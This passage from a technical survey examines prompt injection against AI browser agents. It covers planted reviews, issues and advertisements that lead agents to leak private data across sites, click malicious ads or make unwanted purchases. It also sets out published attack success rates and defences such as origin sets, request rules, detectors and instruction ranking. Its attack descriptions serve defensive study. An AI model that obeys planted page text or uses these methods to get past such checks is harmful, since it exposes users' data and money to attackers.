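A browser runs a permitted script exactly as written, whereas a model may ignore a planted instruction or follow it only when the wording suits the task. This makes the attack less reliable but also makes defences harder to test, since a malicious review that fails against one model may work against another. A developer can fix a hole that lets scripts through the review form without changing what honest customers can write. There is no equivalent fix for planted instructions on a site whose purpose is to publish text and pictures.

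Some manipulation has no counterpart in scripting. A fake review might persuade the agent, as it might persuade a person, that one tie is better than another. Villa and Tan leave this out of their defence because they consider it a moderation problem older than web agents. They try to prevent actions that go beyond what the user asked for, and she asked the agent to choose a tie.

In cross-site scripting, the planted code has to run on the site whose data the attacker wants. Wang and colleagues point out that with an agent, the attacker can plant text on one site and obtain data from another, because the agent visits both.

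### How an agent carries data between sites

*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng et al., 2025) analyses an attack on Operator, an OpenAI web agent. The user asks the agent to investigate an issue on GitHub, a code-sharing site where anyone can post an issue in a public project. The issue contains instructions to open Hacker News, a discussion site where the user is logged in, copy her private email address from her profile and send it to the attacker's site.

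The browser would block a script on GitHub from reading the Hacker News profile because the two sites have different origins. But the agent opens Hacker News as the user would, and the browser shows it the profile because she is logged in. The address in the profile then stays in the agent's record of earlier steps, and the model can copy it into a form or URL on any other site. The browser treats this as typing, and the same-origin policy has never restricted what a person copies from one site and types into another.

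Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published in January 2026, breaks such attacks into separate movements of data. The security company defines four zones: the conversation with the agent, the outside servers that run the model, the sites the user visits and the wider internet. Untrusted text can enter the conversation from the internet, and private data can enter it from a site where the user is logged in. Data from the conversation can change something on such a site, or leave in a request to an outside server. Each movement may be harmless on its own, but most of the company's attacks combine two or three.

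In one test, planted text made an agent look up the user's name on a page where she was logged in, then reveal it through the address of the next page it opened. This worked because the browser automatically sent the agent's requests with her login cookies, the small files a site uses to recognise a returning user. In another test, planted text made the agent log the user in to the attacker's account, where she might enter private information, thinking the account was hers.

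A third attack stayed on a single site. The team sent a user a direct message on Instagram containing instructions for the agent. When the user asked for a summary of the latest message, the agent followed the instructions and collected contact names or parts of other conversations. If the agent had a tool for interacting with the page, it could send this information back through the Instagram chat. Trail of Bits didn't name the browsers because the vendors had declined coordinated disclosure. It also gave no success rates, so its results are good evidence that the attacks are possible but don't show how often they work.

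### Tests on named browsers

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington tested seven products in late January and early February 2026: Brave Leo AI, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity Comet. They tested Atlas both with and without Agent Mode, which lets it act on pages. They built small websites on two domains and asked each agent questions whose answers revealed what it could see. For example, one page stated which animals a fictional Alice liked, and a frame inside it contained further information. If an agent mentioned the frame's contents, it must have been able to read them.

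Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet read frames from other origins, while Brave, Edge, Firefox and Atlas without Agent Mode didn't read frames at all, even from the same origin. However, Edge was the only product that read open tabs from other origins without asking permission. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read passwords that the screen showed only as dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own code inside any page or frame, which the researchers considered the most dangerous ability because the code would run with the rights of that page.

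Reading a frame from another origin becomes dangerous when the agent can also write. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this in two ways on Atlas in Agent Mode. In the first, the outer page contained an instruction to copy a frame's contents into a form, which automatically submitted them to the attacker. In the second, the instruction was in the frame, and the stolen data came from the surrounding page. The second attack matters more for the bow-tie page, because an advertiser's frame sits inside a page that shows the shopper's name and basket. The first is less practical because sites with private data often refuse to load inside other sites' frames, and browsers may withhold the login cookies.

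To see whether an agent would act on a page's instructions, the researchers asked it to do what the page said rather than writing a sophisticated injection. Atlas complied, while Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet refused. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full end-to-end injection. That is a fair criticism of the study as a measure of present danger, but the researchers wanted to learn what would stop an attacker once an injection worked. In the four products that read frames, the main safeguard was the model's own resistance. The University of Washington later reported useful exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave.

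Wang and colleagues did test injections. An agent first did a harmless task on a page with private information, such as an airline account or an inbox. It then did another harmless task on a second site, where the researchers had planted a request for that information. They counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the requested data into the second site. Most of the pages were imitations, so no real person's data was at risk.

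BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, was less likely to leak data when the attacker controlled only part of the page. Running on GPT-5.4 with handwritten planted text, it leaked in 81% to 100% of runs on an imitation of Google Forms, where the attacker owned the whole form, and in 3% to 42% on an imitation of Reddit, where the attacker could write only a post or comment. The rates within each range varied with the type of private page. Control of the page can't fully explain the difference between the sites, because the rate was mostly above half on GitHub, where the attacker was also an ordinary user. On Reddit, a program that repeatedly revised the planted text raised the range to between 31% and 73%.

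The researchers had to test commercial browsers by hand, so they did only three runs for each combination of sites. ChatGPT Atlas, running on GPT-5.5, leaked in 29 of 30 runs on the form and 20 of 30 on Reddit. Samples this small give only rough estimates, but the frequent leaks make it hard to attribute the BrowserOS results to a weak open-source design.

Data can also cross between sites without an attacker. Wang and colleagues put a private page in a frame inside another site, then asked BrowserOS to summarise everything on the page in a text box there. The agent copied private data from the frame in every run. Asking for everything on the page almost guaranteed this result. The researchers saw no such leaks when the agent visited the two sites one after the other without planted text. A person might not have noticed that the frame came from another site, but would probably have left their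 insurance details out of a public post.

An agent may give information away without copying anything. *AgentTell* (2026) measures how much one site can infer about the user's state on another from the agent's choices during its task, with no hostile text and the same-origin policy intact. For example, a hotel site could guess that a user's calendar is full on the dates her agent skips.

### Limiting an agent by origin

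Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content had entered the conversation. With an empty list, the agent could send requests anywhere. With one origin listed, it could send requests only to that origin, and with two or more it could send none, because no one could tell which origin had influenced the model. This would block the theft of the Hacker News address, but also much ordinary work, such as comparing ties at two shops and buying the cheaper one.

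SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built into BrowserOS, is less restrictive. It labels data with its origin when the agent reads it and applies the same label to whatever the model produces from that data. Before the agent writes to a site, SOPGuard compares the labels with the site's origin and asks the user for permission if they differ. In the researchers' tests, this eliminated the leaks and increased running time by 2% to 6%.

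Neither method would detect Eve's review. The marketplace delivers the review, displays the user's saved details and receives the reply, so every step has the same origin. The Instagram attack would go undetected for the same reason if the agent sent the stolen messages back through the chat.

Google has built limits of this kind into Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes Agent Origin Sets, which restrict an agent to origins related to its current task. The planning model can propose an origin, but a separate gating function that isn't exposed to untrusted page content decides whether to admit it. The agent may only read content from origins in one set, but may also click and type on those in another. If a frame's origin is in neither set, the browser doesn't show the frame to the model.

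On the bow-tie page, the full design would remove the outside company's banner before the model could read it. If Eve's review took over the agent, the sets would stop the agent from opening the user's bank or email, unless the task called for them. But the marketplace has to be in the set that allows clicking and typing, or the agent couldn't order the tie. The review has the same origin as the buy button, so it gets the same permission.

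Chrome's second protection, the User Alignment Critic, is more useful here because it checks each action before the browser carries it out. It is a separate model that rejects any action that doesn't serve the user's stated goal. It receives only a description of the action, without the page's unfiltered content, so instructions planted in a review can't reach it directly. If an agent ordering a tie tried to post card details under a review, the critic would have good grounds to reject the action.

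The critic would have a harder time if Eve only wanted the agent to buy a different tie. Adding a tie to the basket serves the user's goal, and the critic doesn't see the reviews it would need to judge whether that tie is the best-reviewed one. The remaining safeguard is the user. Parker writes that the agent will try to pause for permission, or hand over to the user, before it completes a purchase. This helps if the user checks the choice, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which people often overlooked warnings or approved them out of habit.

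Unlike the full design, the first version of Agent Origin Sets tracked only the origins on which the agent could act. Google then launched auto browse, which lets Gemini open sites and click for the user, on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). The Washington tests, from around the same time, found that Gemini could read frames from other origins, as one would expect if the browser limited writing but not reading. Google Cloud describes the critic and the restriction to relevant origins as protections for auto browse. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also question how the gating function decides what is relevant and how well it would withstand an attacker, and Parker's description does not settle either point.

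### Rules on web requests

An origin is too coarse a unit for isolating Eve's attack, and a click is too vague because its effect depends on the page. Blocking navigation to a particular site doesn't work well either. When Meng and colleagues barred an agent from opening Hacker News directly, it searched for the site and clicked on the result.

Their system, ceLLMate, controls the requests that a browser sends to a site's server. Whatever an agent clicks, an order is placed only when the browser sends a request with a recognisable address and format. The site's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which matches each type of request to an action such as viewing the basket or placing an order. They or another trusted party also write rules, such as a maximum amount per order. At the start of a task, a language model reads the user's instructions and the available rules, but no web pages,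 and selects the rules that the task needs. Once the user confirms them, a browser extension checks every request against these rules, which stay fixed unless the user changes them.

For the bow-tie task, the rules might let the agent view products, change the basket and place an order of up to $50. The agent couldn't post a reply to Eve, change the password or alter the account settings, even if her review had misled it. With only a limit on the amount, it could still place two orders of $49, so the system can also count order requests and allow only one.

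Meng and colleagues tested the enforcement on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, against an attacker with complete control of the agent. They took 12 attack goals, such as deleting a project or adding an attacker's access key, from WASP, a set of prompt injection tests, and wrote a script to carry out each one directly. The rules for commenting on or upvoting an issue blocked all 12. This is stronger evidence than a test in which a model might have ignored the attack anyway, but it covers one site and only actions that the rules excluded. In a separate test on 209 shopping, travel and software tasks, three language models selected the correct rules in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and type of site.

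The approach depends on cooperation from sites. The researchers wrote GitLab's list of 51 actions by hand, and developers would have to update such a list whenever they changed the relevant parts of a site. If an entry is missing or wrong, the user is no better protected than before. The extension also doesn't cover WebSockets, continuous connections that many sites use for live updates. The user has to name the site in her request, so the system grants nothing for "purchase a coffee maker" because it can't tell where the agent may shop.

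Even a complete list can't separate a good order from a bad one when both take the same form. If a planted review persuades the agent to buy a rival's tie for $45, the browser sends a permitted request for a permitted amount. The same problem arises in the remaining WASP scenarios, which take place on a Reddit-style forum. There the attacker mostly wants the agent to post phishing links or abuse, and posting is part of the user's task. On the marketplace, a user who asked her agent to answer questions about a tie would have to allow replies, and the same rule would allow a reply containing her card number. Meng and colleagues leave such cases to finer rules, checks by the site or other defences.

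## How often does planted text take over an agent, and do filters or training stop it?

Eve's review has the same origin as the marketplace, and she may ask for something that the user's task already permits, so an agent can't rely on browser rules to stop the attack. The remaining defenses are the model's own resistance and any filter that checks the page first. Researchers have reported success rates for planted text from 0% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the attacker could write, what the researchers counted as success, and which model they tested.

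### Comments and issues

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) gave its attacker roughly Eve's powers. The attacker could open an issue, write a post or leave a comment on working copies of GitLab and a Reddit-style forum, but couldn't change the layout, add a pop-up or edit other people's words. Each test paired an easy request from the user, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue, with one of 21 attacker goals. These included deleting the user's project and replacing her email address with the attacker's. Each goal was tested with two user requests and two ways of writing the planted text, for a total of 84 tests.

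The researchers measured attack success in two ways. GPT-4o read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the attack had diverted it from the user's task. A program also checked the site's final state to see whether the attacker's goal had been reached. The table gives the results for agents without an added warning about instructions in web pages.

| Model | Form of the page | Agent diverted | Attacker's goal reached | User's task completed |
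|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Accessibility tree | 34.5% | 2.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o | Accessibility tree | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o | Tree and numbered screenshot | 42.9% | 3.6% | 69.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | Accessibility tree | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Screenshot | 58.3% | 6.0% | 56.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Screenshot | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |

Newer models have superseded all of these. The 1.2% for GPT-4o is one successful attack out of 84, so small differences in the fourth column mean little, but the gap between the third and fourth columns is too large to be chance. Most of the attacker's goals took several steps, and the agents failed to carry them through. The researchers labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand and found that it sometimes returned to the user's task, but often clicked on something irrelevant while still reasoning towards the attacker's goal.

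Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". It is unreliable protection because it weakens as agents improve. Attacks reached their goal most often against o1, which also did best on ordinary tasks. The diversion rate is therefore the more relevant measure of risk for a capable modern agent, unless developers have also made the model harder to mislead.

Planted text diverted Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 50.0% of tests when the text mentioned the user's actual request and in 32.1% when it was generic, even though the researchers had warned the model about instructions in web pages. For GPT-4o, the rates were 22.6% and 7.1%. Eve doesn't know what each shopper has asked for, but she can make a good guess on a page that sells a bow tie.

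*WASP* covers only two sites, with two user requests on each. Meng and colleagues also object that its planted text stays the same however the agent responds. They call for a benchmark that covers many sites and tasks, with an attacker that adjusts its text. No one has built one yet, and the low rates in the fourth column come from a few handwritten attacks. They may be well below what a determined attacker could achieve.

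### Advertisements

The attacker in *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) was an advertiser who could use only what an advertising platform would accept: text, images and a link, with no code. The attacker did not know which model would read the advertisement or what the user wanted. The researchers copied display formats from Google AdSense and placed the advertisements in two existing sets of agent tasks, VisualWebArena (mock websites) and OSWorld (a whole desktop computer). The text presented clicking on the advertisement as necessary to finish the agent's task.

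The standard advertisement in these tests was a pop-up, and an attack succeeded if the agent clicked it. On VisualWebArena, adding a screenshot to the accessibility tree raised a simple agent's click rate from 73.2% to 93.5% with GPT-4o, from 37.9% to 66.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 31.5% to 67.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A screenshot made no clear difference in the calendar test described earlier, so its effect probably depends on the attack. A pop-up stands out more on a screen than in a list of text.

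UI-TARS, a small model built to operate screens, clicked in only 21.6% of OSWorld's browser tasks, compared with 80% to 86% for GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues suspect that UI-TARS stays more focused on the task. These models are now out of date.

Clicking the advertisement usually did little damage to the user's own task. With a tree and a screenshot, GPT-4o completed 45.8% of tasks with the advertisement present and 44.9% without it, so a user who checked only the result would see nothing wrong. A click is also a much less serious outcome than deleting a project. *AdInject* argues that the click is still the decisive step, because the attacker controls everything on the page that opens. That is plausible, but the success rates measure only whether the agent clicked.

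The researchers also tried a warning written with specific knowledge of the attack. About half of the attacks still succeeded.

### Reviews, posts and invitations

*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the highest attack success rates, from 80% to 100% depending on the attack. The attacker could plant text in comments, reviews, forum posts and advertisements. The study tested four agents, including OpenAI's Operator and the open-source Browser Use, against nine kinds of harm. The harms included leaking the user's passwords, stealing files from their computer, posting in their name and switching on their camera.

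Their planted text looked like help with the user's task, such as a notice that the page was out of date or a tip for getting a fuller answer, and didn't tell the agent to abandon anything. This worked especially well when the request was open-ended, such as summarising a page, because the agent was planning its own steps and could mistake the planted one for part of the task.

Some of the attacks also depended on where the agent ran. Switching on the camera required an agent installed as an extension in the user's own browser, and a site that already had permission to use the camera. An agent in an isolated remote browser doesn't have those permissions. Opening an address or joining a call also takes fewer steps than most of the goals in *WASP*, which may explain part of the gap between the two studies. The agents and models date from 2025.

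*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* found that planted text misled six models in an average of 25% of tasks. The rates ranged from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1, both since superseded. Small changes to the interface or context could double the rate, so a model's resistance can vary even within one study.

More recent evidence about finished products comes from demonstrations. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* describes an August 2026 talk at the Black Hat security conference in which researchers from the company Zenity took over five AI browsers and extensions through calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. They had ChatGPT Atlas order a cheap item from Amazon and then get Amazon's shopping assistant to swap it for a games console. They also made the Claude extension send phishing emails and Gemini in Chrome delete a user's cloud servers.

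Chrome was the hardest to hijack. The team got it to open a malicious address only by splitting the address into pieces for Gemini to reassemble. According to SC Media, Google was the only one of the five companies to fix every reported flaw. Some of the others replied that they couldn't reproduce a flaw or didn't consider it worth fixing. The talk shows that skilled people could still hijack commercial agents in the summer of 2026, but not how many attempts they needed.

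### Rates that developers report for current models

Developers test their models before release and publish some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a model. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes a browser test with 129 environments that Anthropic kept out of training. Each contains an attack by professional red-teamers, people hired to break the system. Anthropic chose environments in which the agent always reads the attack. The attacker gets ten attempts at each, and a program checks whether the attack worked.

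| Model, with extended reasoning | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments broken at least once | Successful attempts, with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |

Auto mode is Anthropic's strongest set of protections. It combines probes, which check what the agent's tools return for planted instructions, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic ran the tests in its Cowork product, which always uses the probes, so no customer faces the rates in the second column. The rates in the last column apply only to customers who have switched on auto mode, and the card has no browser result for probes alone.

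The zeros are good results, but they come from a limited number of cases. As a rough statistical rule, no failures in 129 environments is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2% in similar ones. In the second column, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about 30 times as often as attacks on Sonnet 5, a model of the same generation, so resistance evidently doesn't come automatically with each new model.

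Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, so the July figures are for an earlier generation.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's own automated test, up from 96.23%. The share of successful attacks therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them.

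Another of OpenAI's tests is closer to Eve's situation. An agent doing a browsing task finds a simulated message board with planted posts that encourage it to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, followed those instructions in 52% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% doesn't estimate how often it happens on ordinary forums.

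Not every developer publishes comparable figures. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared the latest safety documents from four companies and found no injection test in Google's material for its Gemini 3 models. Two months later, Google's browser held up best in Zenity's demonstrations, so a missing figure is a reason for caution but not evidence of a weak product.

### Why rates from different tests don't compare

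Several of these tests include GPT-5.6 Sol, so comparing its results across them can show how much the rate depends on the test.

| Test | Attempts allowed | Rate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan set of 1,130 attacks, reported by Anthropic | 1 | 3.1% |
| Gray Swan set of 1,130 attacks, reported by Anthropic | 15 | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan set of 1,810 attacks, reported by OpenAI | 15 | 27.0% |
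| Message board with planted posts, reported by OpenAI | One per run | 52% |

Gray Swan is a company that runs public contests in which people try to hijack agents. The two sets of its attacks share a name and an origin, but OpenAI's also includes attacks from a later contest, which is probably one reason the same model scored 20.0% on one and 27.0% on the other. Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0% on the first set and GPT-6 Astra scored 8.5% on the second, again with 15 attempts. The two models faced different attacks, so these scores don't show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant. Both sets consist of coding, computer-use and tool-use tasks, so neither measures what happens on a page full of reviews.

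Even within one test, the success rate depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeded with probability *p*, independently of the others, at least one of *k* attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Sol's rate of 3.1% per attempt would then give about 38% after 15 attempts. The measured figure is 20.0%, presumably because attacks succeed much more often on some tasks than on others.

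An attacker's success rate can be much higher over many attempts than on a single one. In Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of all attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the scenarios (33%). In an earlier test of Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, reported by VentureBeat, the success rate rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th.

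Studies also count different outcomes as success. An "attack success rate" may measure clicks, as in *AdInject*, diversions of the agent, as in *WASP*, or completed payments. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* uses three levels of hijacking, so readers can see how far each attack got.

All of these rates cover only cases where the agent encounters an attack. An agent doing ordinary shopping may read hundreds of pages without encountering one, so estimating a user's risk also requires knowing how common planted instructions are.

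### Planted text on the open web

Google scanned two to three billion crawled pages a month for planted instructions and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. That is a fast increase, but the initial number of cases can't be worked out from the percentage alone. The scan also has a serious gap for anyone worried about reviews and comments, because it left out social media, where strangers write nearly all of the text.

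The two campaigns Zscaler found, described earlier, show that criminals have gone beyond experiments. Four of the 26 models paid in the company's July 2026 test, but this count of models doesn't measure the success rate per visit.

The attackers also owned the sites Zscaler described, so they had far more freedom than Eve has in a review form. But Eve benefits from the marketplace's good reputation, and neither a blocklist of bad sites nor a careful choice of shop would keep an agent away from her review. In the collection by Khodayari and colleagues, user contributions made up under 2% of the instructions from the general crawl, which suggests that attacks like hers are still rare. However, a general crawl may miss many of the pages where people post.

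### Filters that look for planted instructions

A filter, or detector, checks a page for attacks before the agent reads it. BrowseSafe, a model from the AI company Perplexity, is trained to detect whether a page's HTML contains instructions aimed at an agent. WebSentinel, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), also tries to locate the planted text. This is particularly useful on a mixed page, because software could then remove one review and leave the description, the price and the other reviews in place. A filter that only classifies the page as a whole has to block the bow tie listing along with Eve's review.

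*WAInjectBench* (2025) was the first benchmark of prompt-injection detectors for web agents. It categorizes attacks and detection methods, and tests detectors on harmful and harmless samples of text and images. Some detectors did reasonably well against explicit written instructions and visible changes to images, but they mostly failed when the text gave no explicit instruction or the image changes were too faint to see.

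The weakness matters because attackers can choose their wording. A planted tip like those in *Mind the Web* reads much like honest advice from a customer. Either a helpful buyer or Eve could write "Check the size chart on the maker's site first", and the difference is where the link leads.

False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages and an agent reads one page per step, the chance of at least one false alarm in 120 steps, the maximum Nikolić and colleagues allowed their agents, is about 70%, assuming the errors are independent. At 0.1%, it is about 11%. Users who see that many warnings will probably start approving them without reading them, so developers have good reason to let doubtful text through.

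Filters have nevertheless improved. In a browser test of older models, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks that Claude Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded. The rate was 7.6% with the company's old safeguards and 1.4% with its improved ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the corresponding rates were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%.

### Training models to rank instructions

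The other approach is to train the model to ignore planted text. Under a scheme called the instruction hierarchy, developers train a model to rank messages by source. Rules from the model's developer and the company that built the agent come first, then the user's request, and last whatever the agent's tools return, including web pages. If a page contains an order that conflicts with the user's request, the model should follow the user.

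Early versions gave disappointing results. In *WASP*, Evtimov and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini in a set-up that put all web content in the lowest rank. Attacks never reached their goal, compared with 2.4% of tests in the ordinary set-up, but they diverted the agent in 53.6% of tests, up from 34.5%. The agent also completed only 29.8% of the users' tasks, down from 75.0%. The software around the model also differed, so the ranking may not explain all of these changes. The agent that attacks diverted most often, o1, had been trained on the same scheme.

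A written warning did better. When the researchers told GPT-4o in its standing instructions not to obey web pages, the diversion rate fell from 32.1% to 16.7%, and the agent completed slightly more of the users' tasks.

More recently, OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that writes new injections while the model learns to resist them and still finish its legitimate work. Successful attacks fell to 0.21%, which suggests that this adversarial training works at least against the attacks in OpenAI's test. Those attacks also came from GPT-Red evaluations, so outside tests such as Gray Swan's are a better guide to unfamiliar attacks. In Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate against Astra was 8.5% after 15 attempts, with its safeguards on. This is a large improvement on 27.0%, but an attacker who keeps trying can still sometimes succeed.

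Ranking also doesn't distinguish between the parts of a mixed page, because the page normally reaches the model as a single message. The marketplace's menu, the seller's description and Eve's review all get the same low rank. The model learns that none of them may overrule the user, but not which to believe when the user's request leaves a choice open, and most of a shopping task consists of such choices. The model should heed a note at checkout that the buyer must select a size, but not a similar note inside a review, and it has to tell them apart by their wording and layout.

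### Attackers who adapt

A defence can look strong because its designers tested it only against existing attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, including filters and trained resistance, that were meant to stop prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to break a model's rules). They adapted their attacks to each defence. Some attacks came from programs that searched for better wording, and others from people. More than 90% of the attacks succeeded against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

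Developers appear to have accepted the criticism. Anthropic cites the paper in its warning that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and it now emphasises tests in which the attacker learns from the model's responses. OpenAI's training against GPT-Red follows the same logic. *WARD* (2026) offers a web-agent defence meant to withstand adaptive attacks. A defence trained against one adaptive attacker may still fail against another who studies it later, so none of this refutes Nasr and colleagues.

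Anthropic's result of zero with auto mode needs the same scrutiny, because the card doesn't establish that auto mode was on when the red-teamers refined their attacks by interacting with the model. If it was off, the result shows only that attacks designed for an unprotected model rarely get past the protections, and an attacker who practises against the complete product would be a harder test.

How realistic such an attacker is remains debatable. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know exactly which system they face, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is true of a stranger probing a bank's private agent. But Eve can subscribe to the same commercial browser agent as her victims, test her review privately on a copy of the marketplace page, rewrite it until it works, and post only the final version.

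The best argument for keeping filters and trained resistance is that far fewer attacks succeed against both together. For Claude Opus 4.8, auto mode reduced the share of successful attempts from 31.5% to 0.08%. Two independent layers would achieve this if each missed about one attack in 20. Anthropic designed its layers with this independence in mind. The probes check what comes in and the classifier checks what the agent is about to do, so wording that deceives the probes may not deceive the classifier. Careless attacks, which probably make up most of those on the open web, should fail at one layer or the other.

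A low hijacking rate is still weak protection against a planted review that thousands of agents will read. If 0.2% of readings led to a hijacking, 10,000 visits would produce about 20 hijacked agents. The actual number would probably be well below or well above that, because agents running on the same model tend to respond alike. Most versions of the review would hijack no agents, but one that worked could hijack a large share of those that read it.

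Fortune (2025) reported in December that OpenAI thinks some attacks on AI browsers are likely here to stay, and ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers* quotes the company as calling the problem "unlikely to ever be fully solved". A filter that judges meaning is usually a language model too, and it has to read the review to judge it, so Eve can write text aimed at both the filter and the agent.

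## Can the parts be told apart without reading them?

Eve controls the wording of her review, but not where the page displays it. The marketplace's developers built a container for reviews, and her text appears inside it whatever she types. If software could recognise untrusted content from the container alone, it could label her review before any model read it.

### The web entanglement problem

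Some agents act through named functions instead of web pages. A function called "send_email", with fields for the recipient, subject and body, does the same thing whatever the inbox contains, so a developer can write a security rule for it in advance. A web agent has only general commands such as "click", and their effect depends on the page.

Villa and Tan call the resulting difficulty the web entanglement problem. A defence needs the page's structure before it can decide what the agent may read or click, but the structure comes mixed with text from sellers, customers and advertisers. If a language model reads the whole page to sort it into trusted and untrusted parts, it also reads Eve's review, which might claim that the next section is an official notice from the marketplace. The labels would then depend on a model that Eve can mislead as easily as she can mislead the agent.

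Some defences with strong guarantees take the labels as given. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) gives a security argument for agents that operate graphical interfaces. The argument assumes that the software has already identified the trusted elements and classified everything an attacker controls as untrusted. If one of Eve's sentences has the wrong label, the argument no longer applies to that sentence.

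### What the honest owner is for

Every method below also relies on the earlier assumption that the site's owner is honest. A guarantee has to start from something trusted, and Nikolić and colleagues consider this a modest assumption because a malicious site can do harm as soon as it loads. The owner is also responsible for preventing cross-site scripting, since a planted script could rewrite the DOM and move hostile text out of the region labelled untrusted.

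Nikolić and colleagues divide honest site owners into active and passive. An active owner labels the untrusted parts of the site's pages. A passive owner does not, so the agent's software has to identify those parts itself.

This definition of honesty is narrow, because an owner can meet it while forgetting to label a new review widget or labeling advertisements in whatever way earns the most money.

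### Labels from the owner

In the system that Nikolić and colleagues built for active owners, a developer adds an attribute to each untrusted element. The sentence in Dana's review would become:

```
<p data-untrusted="true">Stayed in place all evening.</p>
```

When the page loads, a script hides the sentence and puts a numbered placeholder in its place. The script also detects later changes, so it can mask reviews that load as the agent scrolls.

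A single CSS selector can label all the reviews at once. A selector is a pattern that matches elements by tag, class or attribute, and designers normally use it for styling. The selector ".review-card p" would match the text of every review on the marketplace, including any posted later. Nikolić and colleagues labelled GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand and needed 15 to 30 selectors per site.

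Listing the selectors takes an afternoon for someone who knows the site, and the work grows with the kinds of content the site publishes rather than the number of products. But this estimate comes from researchers preparing three sites for an experiment. A site owner would have to keep the list correct through every redesign and cover rarely visited pages, where a missing selector could go unnoticed for months.

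Content that arrives through other companies' scripts is harder to label. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, objects that site owners don't control what these scripts write and don't always know what it will be. On 836 of the 1,270 live pages he studied, a third party's script had changed the site's own elements. A selector for the advertising slot wouldn't match a promotional note that the same script put next to the price. Iqbal also doubts that most owners would label their content, because sites have been slow to adopt even established protections such as Content Security Policy, and many have adopted them only partially.

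Owners may also have reasons to mislabel content. Web developers and browser engineers discussed this in November 2025 at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body. According to the minutes, *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), one participant described a publisher that doesn't want automated visitors and would therefore mark all its articles as untrusted and all its advertisements as trusted. On the bow-tie page, the marketplace would lose revenue if a label made agents skip the sponsored placement.

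Another participant argued that a label steering agents away from content is harmless even if it is wrong, and that labels help defenders more than attackers. A third gave the counterexample of a shop that marks its real price as unsafe and offers agents a "safe" button with a higher one. Such a shop is dishonest by any ordinary standard, though it has planted no instructions. The participants also struggled to say how an agent should treat advertisements. A user planning a trip may want her agent to notice an ad for a discounted flight but ignore one that poses as a virus alert.

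Someone in the discussion mentioned a loose precedent, the "nofollow" mark, which sites commonly put on links in comments to tell search engines that they don't endorse them. It suggests that site owners will label other people's content when the label is simple and protects their own standing. The stakes are lower for nofollow, though, because mislabelling a link can't cause a visitor's money to be spent.

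### Markup standards

Nikolić and colleagues would like websites to mark trust boundaries in a standard way, much as they declare a Content Security Policy. OpenAI already asks site owners to add accessibility labels so that ChatGPT Atlas can use their pages more reliably, and a trust label would be a small addition. No such standard exists yet, and the closest proposals label something other than trust.

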